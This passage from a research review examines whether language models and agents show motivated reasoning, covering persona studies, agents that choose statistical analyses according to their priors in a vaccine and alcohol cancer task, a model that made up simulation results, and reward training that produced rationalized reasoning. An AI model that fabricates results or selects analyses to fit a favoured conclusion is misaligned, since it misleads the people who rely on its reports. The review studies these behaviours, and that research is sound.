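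In one problem, four proteins were equally likely at first, and a single measurement should have raised the probability of one to 96.7 per cent and lowered that of another to 3.3. Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out the other two proteins but gave the remaining pair probabilities of 64.3 and 35.7 per cent. Its odds between them were 1.8:1 instead of 29:1, which amounts to giving the evidence a weight of 0.17 instead of 1 on the scale used for people's responses to news. An experimenter who expected the model to resist that conclusion would have interpreted this as strong resistance.

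When Filbry and colleagues turned on the same model's reasoning mode, which lets it write out intermediate steps before answering, it solved the problem exactly. Without reasoning, all five models they tested did badly, both on the protein problems and in a guessing game that compared the models' answers with their own likelihoods. By the end of the experiments, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, the three models that had such a mode came close to the correct probabilities in the simpler protein problems, and most of their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

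Reasoning was not enough for harder problems with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and made up the results. In one case it gave 85 per cent to a protein that should have had 26 per cent, and only 10 per cent to the most likely one. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 1.5 percentage points of the right probability for every protein. They tested code execution only with this model.

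Instructions can also cause errors that look like the effect of a motive. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found that large models roughly followed Bayes' rule by default when judging evidence from old criminal trials. The models could also imitate motivated updating when the prompt described it.

An experimenter needs to measure a model's unmotivated errors before looking for a motive, as with people. Gemma's mistake in the protein problem changed the odds by a factor of 16, whereas the political wish in Thaler's experiments had an effect equivalent to a factor of 1.25. The neutral comparison problem should use the same numbers, wording, order of questions and reasoning mode as the one in which the model might favour an answer. This is easier with a model than with people, because the same model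 can attempt both versions hundreds of times without remembering either.

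## Testing whether a language model favours a conclusion

One way to ensure that a language model has a conclusion to favour is to tell it to play someone who favours one. Researchers call an instruction such as "You are a conservative Republican" a *persona*. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with traits such as a political affiliation and a gender, and these changed how the models did their tasks. They used their conclusion as the paper's title, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*.

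Pate, He and colleagues tested whether models respond to motives without being given a persona in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026). The researchers ran four experiments on ten models, repeating studies that others had run on Americans' political opinions. One was the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues on party endorsements of a 2007 energy law. The others dealt with new technologies, oil drilling, immigration, taxes and education. The models read the same material as the human participants and answered the same questions, at least 44 times in each condition.

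Pate and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people had the same effect on the models. They used a correlation that is 1 if the conditions rank in the same order for people and for a model, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and only three of the 22 were statistically significant. Many models also declined to answer, some more often in certain conditions. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, mostly declined in the energy experiment when the prompt encouraged loyalty to a party.

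These low correlations are weak evidence that models have no motives. A model without a persona has no party to be loyal to. Pate and colleagues compared its answers with those of Democrats because earlier research had found that most models lean left, but a model can agree with Democrats on policy without wanting to agree with them. The correlations also reflect everything else that varied between conditions, such as the strength of the arguments. When the researchers added personas in one of the four experiments, the models still did not reproduce the human results.

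### What a persona changes

Suppose a model with a Republican persona trusts a report that crime has risen. The persona may have changed the model's prior, because Republicans are more likely to expect such a rise, or it may have given the model a reason to favour that conclusion. It may also have changed only the task, so that the model is predicting what a Republican would say without sharing that opinion.

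*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that partisan personas polarized which political messages models endorsed. It warns against treating such answers as stable attitudes, because they depend so heavily on a simple instruction. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes it harder to distinguish following a role from having a motive. It explains the motivated numeracy experiment by proposing that an implicit norm, tied to a person's social identity, steers her chain of thought toward the answer that suits her group. If that is right, human partisans are also following a role of sorts, though unlike a model's persona, it can't be removed by editing a prompt.

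Personas can also affect how well a model reasons. According to *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models scored an average of 33 per cent lower on reasoning problems when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. A persona study therefore needs neutral problems for comparison, like the skin-cream table in the numeracy experiment.

### The same data with three labels

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash without personas, relying on the beliefs the models already had. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they could open files, write and run code, and decide which analyses to do.

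The main task was to decide whether an exposure causes cancer of the pharynx, part of the throat. Yang described the exposure as COVID-19 vaccination, an unnamed "exposure X" or regular alcohol use. To measure the agents' priors, Yang showed them two of these claims at a time and asked which was more likely to be true. Three claims make three pairs, and Yang used each pair in both orders, with nine versions of the question and three phrasings of the claims, which gives 3 × 2 × 9 × 3 = 162 comparisons. Each claim *j* then received a strength θⱼ, chosen to fit the formula

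probability of choosing *j* over *k* = e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + e^θₖ)

All four agents rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely. Yang ran the same test on two other topics. The agents rated manipulation more likely in Venezuela's 2024 election than in the 2024 US election, and gave Turkey a better chance of defeating Cyprus in 2028 than China of defeating Taiwan. Their ratings for an unnamed country fell in between, except that GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unnamed attacker a lower chance than either Turkey or China.

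These strengths show how consistently an agent prefers one claim to another, not how probable it thinks either is. An agent may choose the first of two claims every time whether it gives them probabilities of 12 and 10 per cent or 90 and 1 per cent. Researchers therefore cannot use the strengths to calculate what an agent should have concluded from the data.

For the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented health records, with the same numbers under all three labels. The exposure was harmful, and an agent that adjusted for people's characteristics and health before the exposure would find that the odds of cancer were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for exposed people as for others. But the records also included doctor visits and medicines taken after the exposure, and adjusting for these made the harm look smaller. An exposure that makes people ill may send them to the doctor more often,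 so comparing only people with the same number of visits can hide some of its effect.

In the election data, manipulation accounted for about 0.9 percentage points of the margin, and the agents had to say whether it exceeded 0.5 points. In the military task, the attacker's true chance of success was 58 per cent, and the agents had to say whether it was above 50 per cent. Yang made ten versions of each data set, and each agent analysed every version five times under each label, for 1,800 runs in total.

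Agents said "yes" most often when the label made that answer seem likely to them beforehand, and least often when the label made it seem unlikely. The difference was greatest in medicine, where GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure caused cancer in every run about alcohol but in only 12 per cent of runs about vaccination.

### Reversing the medical data

Yang then did 600 more runs with the medical data reversed, so that the exposure had no effect but adjusting for later visits and medicines made it look harmful. The table gives the percentage of these runs in which each agent wrongly concluded that the exposure caused cancer. The last two columns compare the gap between alcohol and vaccination in these runs with the gap in the original runs.

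| Agent | Vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol | Gap, no real effect (points) | Gap, harmful exposure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 26 | 46 | 44 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18 | 52 | 74 | 56 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 40 | 32 | 6 | Little or none |

To see how the agents reached these conclusions, Yang counted the commands they ran after first doing the correct analysis.

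| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccination | No real effect: alcohol | No real effect: vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 | 4.48 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 | 19.24 | 17.56 | 14.24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 | 4.18 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 | 5.18 | 4.80 | 5.14 |

When the correct analysis found harm, all four agents ran more commands on vaccination than on alcohol. Three of them ran more on alcohol when it found no harm, but that difference was only 0.13 commands for Claude and 0.45 for GLM, and could easily be due to chance.

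The agents' final choice of analysis changed more clearly. When the exposure was harmful, Claude chose an analysis that included later visits or medicines in 66 per cent of vaccination runs and 6 per cent of alcohol runs. GLM did so in 72 per cent of vaccination runs and 40 per cent of alcohol runs. When the exposure had no effect, GLM never chose such an analysis for vaccination but did in 20 per cent of alcohol runs. Gemini's pattern also reversed, from 8 per cent for vaccination and 0 for alcohol when the exposure was harmful to 0 and 12 per cent when it had no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose such an analysis.

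### How an unmotivated analyst could produce the reversal

Yang considers the innocent explanation that alcohol and vaccines might affect the body differently and so call for different analyses. If so, an agent should choose the same analysis for alcohol whatever the data show. Some agents' choices depended on the result, which Yang sees as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning.

But an analyst who is unsure which analysis is valid can reasonably take the result into account. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the valid analysis is A, which excludes the later visits, and a 30 per cent chance that it is B, which includes them. The valid analysis gives the correct answer, and the other is equally likely to show harm or no harm. Before seeing the data, she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the vaccine causes this cancer and a 90 per cent chance that alcohol does.

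In the original data, A shows harm and B does not. Either A is valid and the exposure is harmful, or B is valid and it is harmless. The probability that A is valid is therefore

- for vaccination: 0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 5 per cent
- for alcohol: 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 95 per cent

In the reversed data, A shows no harm and B does. The same calculation gives A a 99 per cent chance of being valid for vaccination and a 21 per cent chance for alcohol. She would choose B for vaccination and A for alcohol in the original data, and the opposite in the reversed data. She has followed Bayes' rule and does not care what causes cancer, yet her choices match the pattern that Yang attributes to motivated reasoning. Koehler's scientists, who rated studies higher when they agreed with the results, may have been making a similar inference.

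She would also have good reason to try another analysis when the result is surprising. If she has run only A and it shows harm, the probability that A is valid is 81 per cent for alcohol but 9 per cent for vaccination.

This defence works only if the analyst is unsure about the method. If she were 99 per cent sure that A was valid, she would still give it a 67 per cent chance after it showed that the vaccine was harmful. A good epidemiologist should be nearly that sure, because adjusting for the consequences of an exposure is a well-known mistake when the aim is to measure its total effect.

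Yang tested the effect of clearer instructions on GLM-5.2. When the prompt stated that the aim was to measure the total effect, the share of vaccination runs that found harm rose from 12 to 28 per cent. When the instructions also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure, it rose to 46 per cent. The share for alcohol stayed at 100 per cent, so the gap between the two topics fell from 88 points to 72 and then 54. This shift could come from a Bayesian who became surer of the method, or from a motivated reasoner of the kind Kunda describes, who needs a plausible justification and has lost one. Ambiguity therefore matters, but the result does not favour either explanation.

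The choice of analysis explains only part of the gap. In the original data, Gemini concluded that the vaccine was harmless in at least 70 per cent of runs, but preferred an analysis with later visits or medicines in only 8 per cent, so in most runs it must have had some other reason to reject the conclusion that the vaccine was harmful. In the reversed data, Claude never preferred such an analysis, and its average estimates were nearly identical under all three labels, but it still blamed alcohol in 24 per cent of runs and vaccination in none. These agents seem to have combined the estimate with their prior beliefs. The prompt allowed this, because it asked for their "best causal interpretation" and not just the numerical results.

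GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent. Yang read its reasoning and concluded that it often applied a fixed rule whatever the result. But in the reversed data, under every label, it wrongly found harm more often than Claude did. Its conclusions also followed its priors in the election task.

### Belief and desirability in the same label

Yang defines motivated reasoning as handling evidence selectively to protect a conclusion that one's prior supports, which this report calls confirmation bias. The experiment measures what the agents believed beforehand but not whether they favoured any conclusion for another reason. Training may well have made them reluctant to say that vaccines cause cancer, but they also have excellent reasons to think that vaccines do not.

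An experimenter could separate the wish to believe from differing priors by finding exposures that an agent considers equally unlikely to cause cancer, such as vaccination and wearing woollen socks. If the agent then demanded more evidence against the vaccine, its priors could not explain the difference. The experimenter should ask for a probability as well as a yes-or-no answer, because a false alarm about a vaccine would do more harm than one about socks. An agent might therefore require stronger evidence before saying "yes" to the vaccine, even if it judged both probabilities correctly.

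### How agents choose among a hundred analyses

The same difficulty arises when researchers assign the agents' beliefs. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents personas that stated a scientific belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to the earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred as its main finding. Twenty agents with each persona worked on each of four questions.

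On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs reported estimates that differed by 0.020 on average. This was 72 per cent of the 0.028 difference among 42 teams of human researchers who had studied the same data. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, so this comparison also concerns belief rather than desire, although it is usually described in terms of ideology.

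Miao and colleagues used records of the agents' work to find where the difference came from. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a final analysis. For example, analyses that counted new arrivals tended to find that immigration increased support for welfare, while analyses that counted all resident immigrants tended to find the opposite. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had 2.2 times the odds of counting new arrivals as agents with the opposite persona.

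The agents' written reasoning is harder to interpret. Two agents saw almost the same small negative estimates. One treated them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other, with the pro-immigration persona, suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and decided to adjust for those differences. Across all the agents' analyses, that adjustment made a negative conclusion somewhat more likely, so an agent looking only for a positive result would have had little reason to choose it, even though the decision looks like an excuse to keep searching. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which describes a method for extracting agents' decisions from their work, also found measurable gaps between their code and their prose, so researchers should check what an agent ran as well as the reasons it gave.

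Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to break any real link with attitudes, and agents with opposite personas still disagreed by 0.008. Choosing among many analyses can create a finding from chance alone. If a hundred independent estimates vary around zero in a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. An agent that picks the estimate it finds most plausible may have no motive to favour a conclusion, but its report will mislead a reader who thinks the number came from the data alone. If the reader shares the agent's prior and combines it with the report, she will count that prior twice.

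The final reports gave few signs that the agent had chosen analyses partly for their results. A different AI model found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Reviewers with statistical training checked 40, and most of them agreed with the model on 31. Each analysis could be defensible even though the agent had chosen it this way.

### Outcomes that people would welcome

Some researchers have looked for optimism in models instead. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. They scored each pair of answers as

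P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

and called a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models had positive averages, from 4 to 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones.

The score equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a positive score shows that a model gives high probabilities to whichever outcome the question names, not that it is optimistic. Swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives a new company a 50 per cent chance of success and a 70 per cent chance of failure scores +20 and counts as optimistic. One that answers 70 and 15 scores −15 and counts as pessimistic, although it gives success a much higher probability than failure. A model that always raises the chance of success by 20 points and lowers the chance of failure by the same amount scores zero.

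Other asymmetries do depend on whether news is good or bad. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that evidence of a patient getting worse moved models' estimates more than matched evidence of improvement did, by about 5 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and 20 when it was strong. This is the opposite of wishful thinking, but it does not necessarily show a pessimistic motive. Signs of decline may be more informative than signs of recovery, and a cautious doctor also takes them more seriously.

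An earlier paper, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), found that models learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, but only when the prompt implied that they had chosen the option. The asymmetry reversed for options they had not chosen. Simulations suggested that this uneven learning was rational in those tasks. The experimenters did not control what the models favoured in either case.

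### Training a model to prefer an answer

Developers can control whether a model favours a conclusion through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An experimenter can reward two identical copies of a model for opposite conclusions. This resembles assigning people a motive at random, except that the copies begin with exactly the same prior beliefs, while two groups of people have the same prior beliefs only on average.

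Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used rewards to train five copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. On questions that offered a safe option and a risky one that might turn out better or worse, they rewarded one copy for recommending the safe option and another for recommending the risky one. On questions about timing, they rewarded one copy for recommending a benefit now and another for recommending a larger benefit later. They rewarded the fifth copy for complying with harmful requests.

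Howe and Carroll then gave the copies new questions, along with written principles that favoured the opposite choice. As training progressed, the copies followed these principles less often and increasingly misinterpreted them or played them down. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward, partly on the grounds that the later reward might no longer be needed in a year. A larger model rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated), and its ratings rose during training for all five copies. They tested only one model and ran each experiment once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

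Copies trained on the same questions came to defend opposite choices, so the questions themselves cannot explain the change. The reward could have changed several things. A copy rewarded for recommending risky options may have learned that they usually turn out well, which is a prior. It may have learned to recommend them whatever outcome it predicts, which is closer to expressive responding. Or it may have learned to interpret each new consideration as favouring risk, which is the only one of the three that is distorted updating.

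The model may instead have been defending an answer it had already given, as someone with confirmation bias would. In the main version of the task, the prompt asked for the right answer before the model worked through the principles. Howe and Carroll also tried telling the model to follow the principles from the start. It followed them more often, but motivated reasoning usually still increased with training. An experimenter could test this further by inserting the trained copy's first answer into an untrained copy's response. If the untrained copy defended it in the same way, the bias would come from the earlier answer and not from the reward.

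Later work has looked inside the model as well as at its written reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) is about detecting motivated reasoning from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before and after it writes its reasoning. If researchers can predict the final answer before the reasoning begins, the reasoning may not have affected the answer. But a strong prior would also make the answer predictable.

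A more direct test varies when the model learns whom the evidence is about. An experimenter could reward one copy of a model for concluding that a fictional company's products are safe, and another for concluding that they are dangerous. Each copy would then read inspection reports and be told, either before or after reading, that they are about this company. The same copy can be tested both ways. If the company's name affects a copy's conclusions more when it comes first, the training has probably affected how the copy reads the reports. The experimenter would also need to test an untrained copy, since the order of questions can affect a model's answers even when it has no motive to favour a conclusion.

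### An uninformative message for a model

An experimenter could also adapt Thaler's test, in which a message gives a Bayesian no evidence about whether its source is truthful. The illustration below uses invented numbers and the copy of the model that was rewarded for calling the company's products safe.

The experimenter asks how many of the company's heaters failed inspection. In many separate conversations, the copy gives an average probability of 48 per cent that the figure is above 4 per cent, and 52 per cent that it is below. In a new conversation, it learns that a computer has chosen one of two sources with equal probability. Source A always sends true messages and source B always sends false ones. The chosen source reports that the figure is below 4 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the message came from A is

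0.5 × 0.52 / (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.48) = 52 per cent

If the message is "above 4 per cent", the probability is 48 per cent. Thaler had to assume that people's guesses were their true medians, but here the experimenter uses the probability the copy gave.

Suppose the copy instead answers 60 per cent after the favourable message and 41 per cent after the unfavourable one. Its odds on source A are 1.38 times too high in the first case (1.5 instead of 1.08) and 1.33 times too low in the second (0.69 instead of 0.92). If training had only taught it that the company's heaters are safe, its answers would be 52 and 48 per cent, which already account for that belief. The differences suggest that the training also affected how it judged the messages.

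Ordinary errors could still produce an excess, so the experimenter would ask an untrained copy the same questions and ask the trained copy about a different company. The copy rewarded for the opposite conclusion should err in the opposite direction. The experimenter would run all the copies in reasoning mode to keep ordinary errors small.

The trained copy might also have learned only to endorse statements that flatter the company. To check, the experimenter could add that the same source has just reported on an unrelated matter, such as whether a coin landed heads. Source A is always right and source B is always wrong, so a copy that puts the probability that the source is A at 60 per cent should give the same probability that this second report is true. If it gives 50 per cent, its stated trust in the source did not carry over to a subject on which training had not taught it to favour either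 answer.

As with people, this test cannot detect a wish that had already shaped the copy's belief before the message arrived. But the experimenter can compare the trained copy with the model as it was before training. If the untrained copy's median for the failure rate is 6 per cent and the trained copy's is 4 per cent, training lowered it by 2 percentage points. This comparison does not show whether the reward created a wish that shifted the belief or taught the copy that the heaters were safe.

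Outsiders also seldom know which answers the developer of a publicly used model rewarded. For some open models, researchers can compare the released assistant with its version from before the final stages of training. Cho and Koshiyama did this for eleven models and found that the later training lowered their score in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. The comparison shows that training can systematically change the probabilities a model reports, although their score does not measure optimism. The same training may also teach a model new facts and new ways of answering, so a change in its probabilities is not enough to show a preference.
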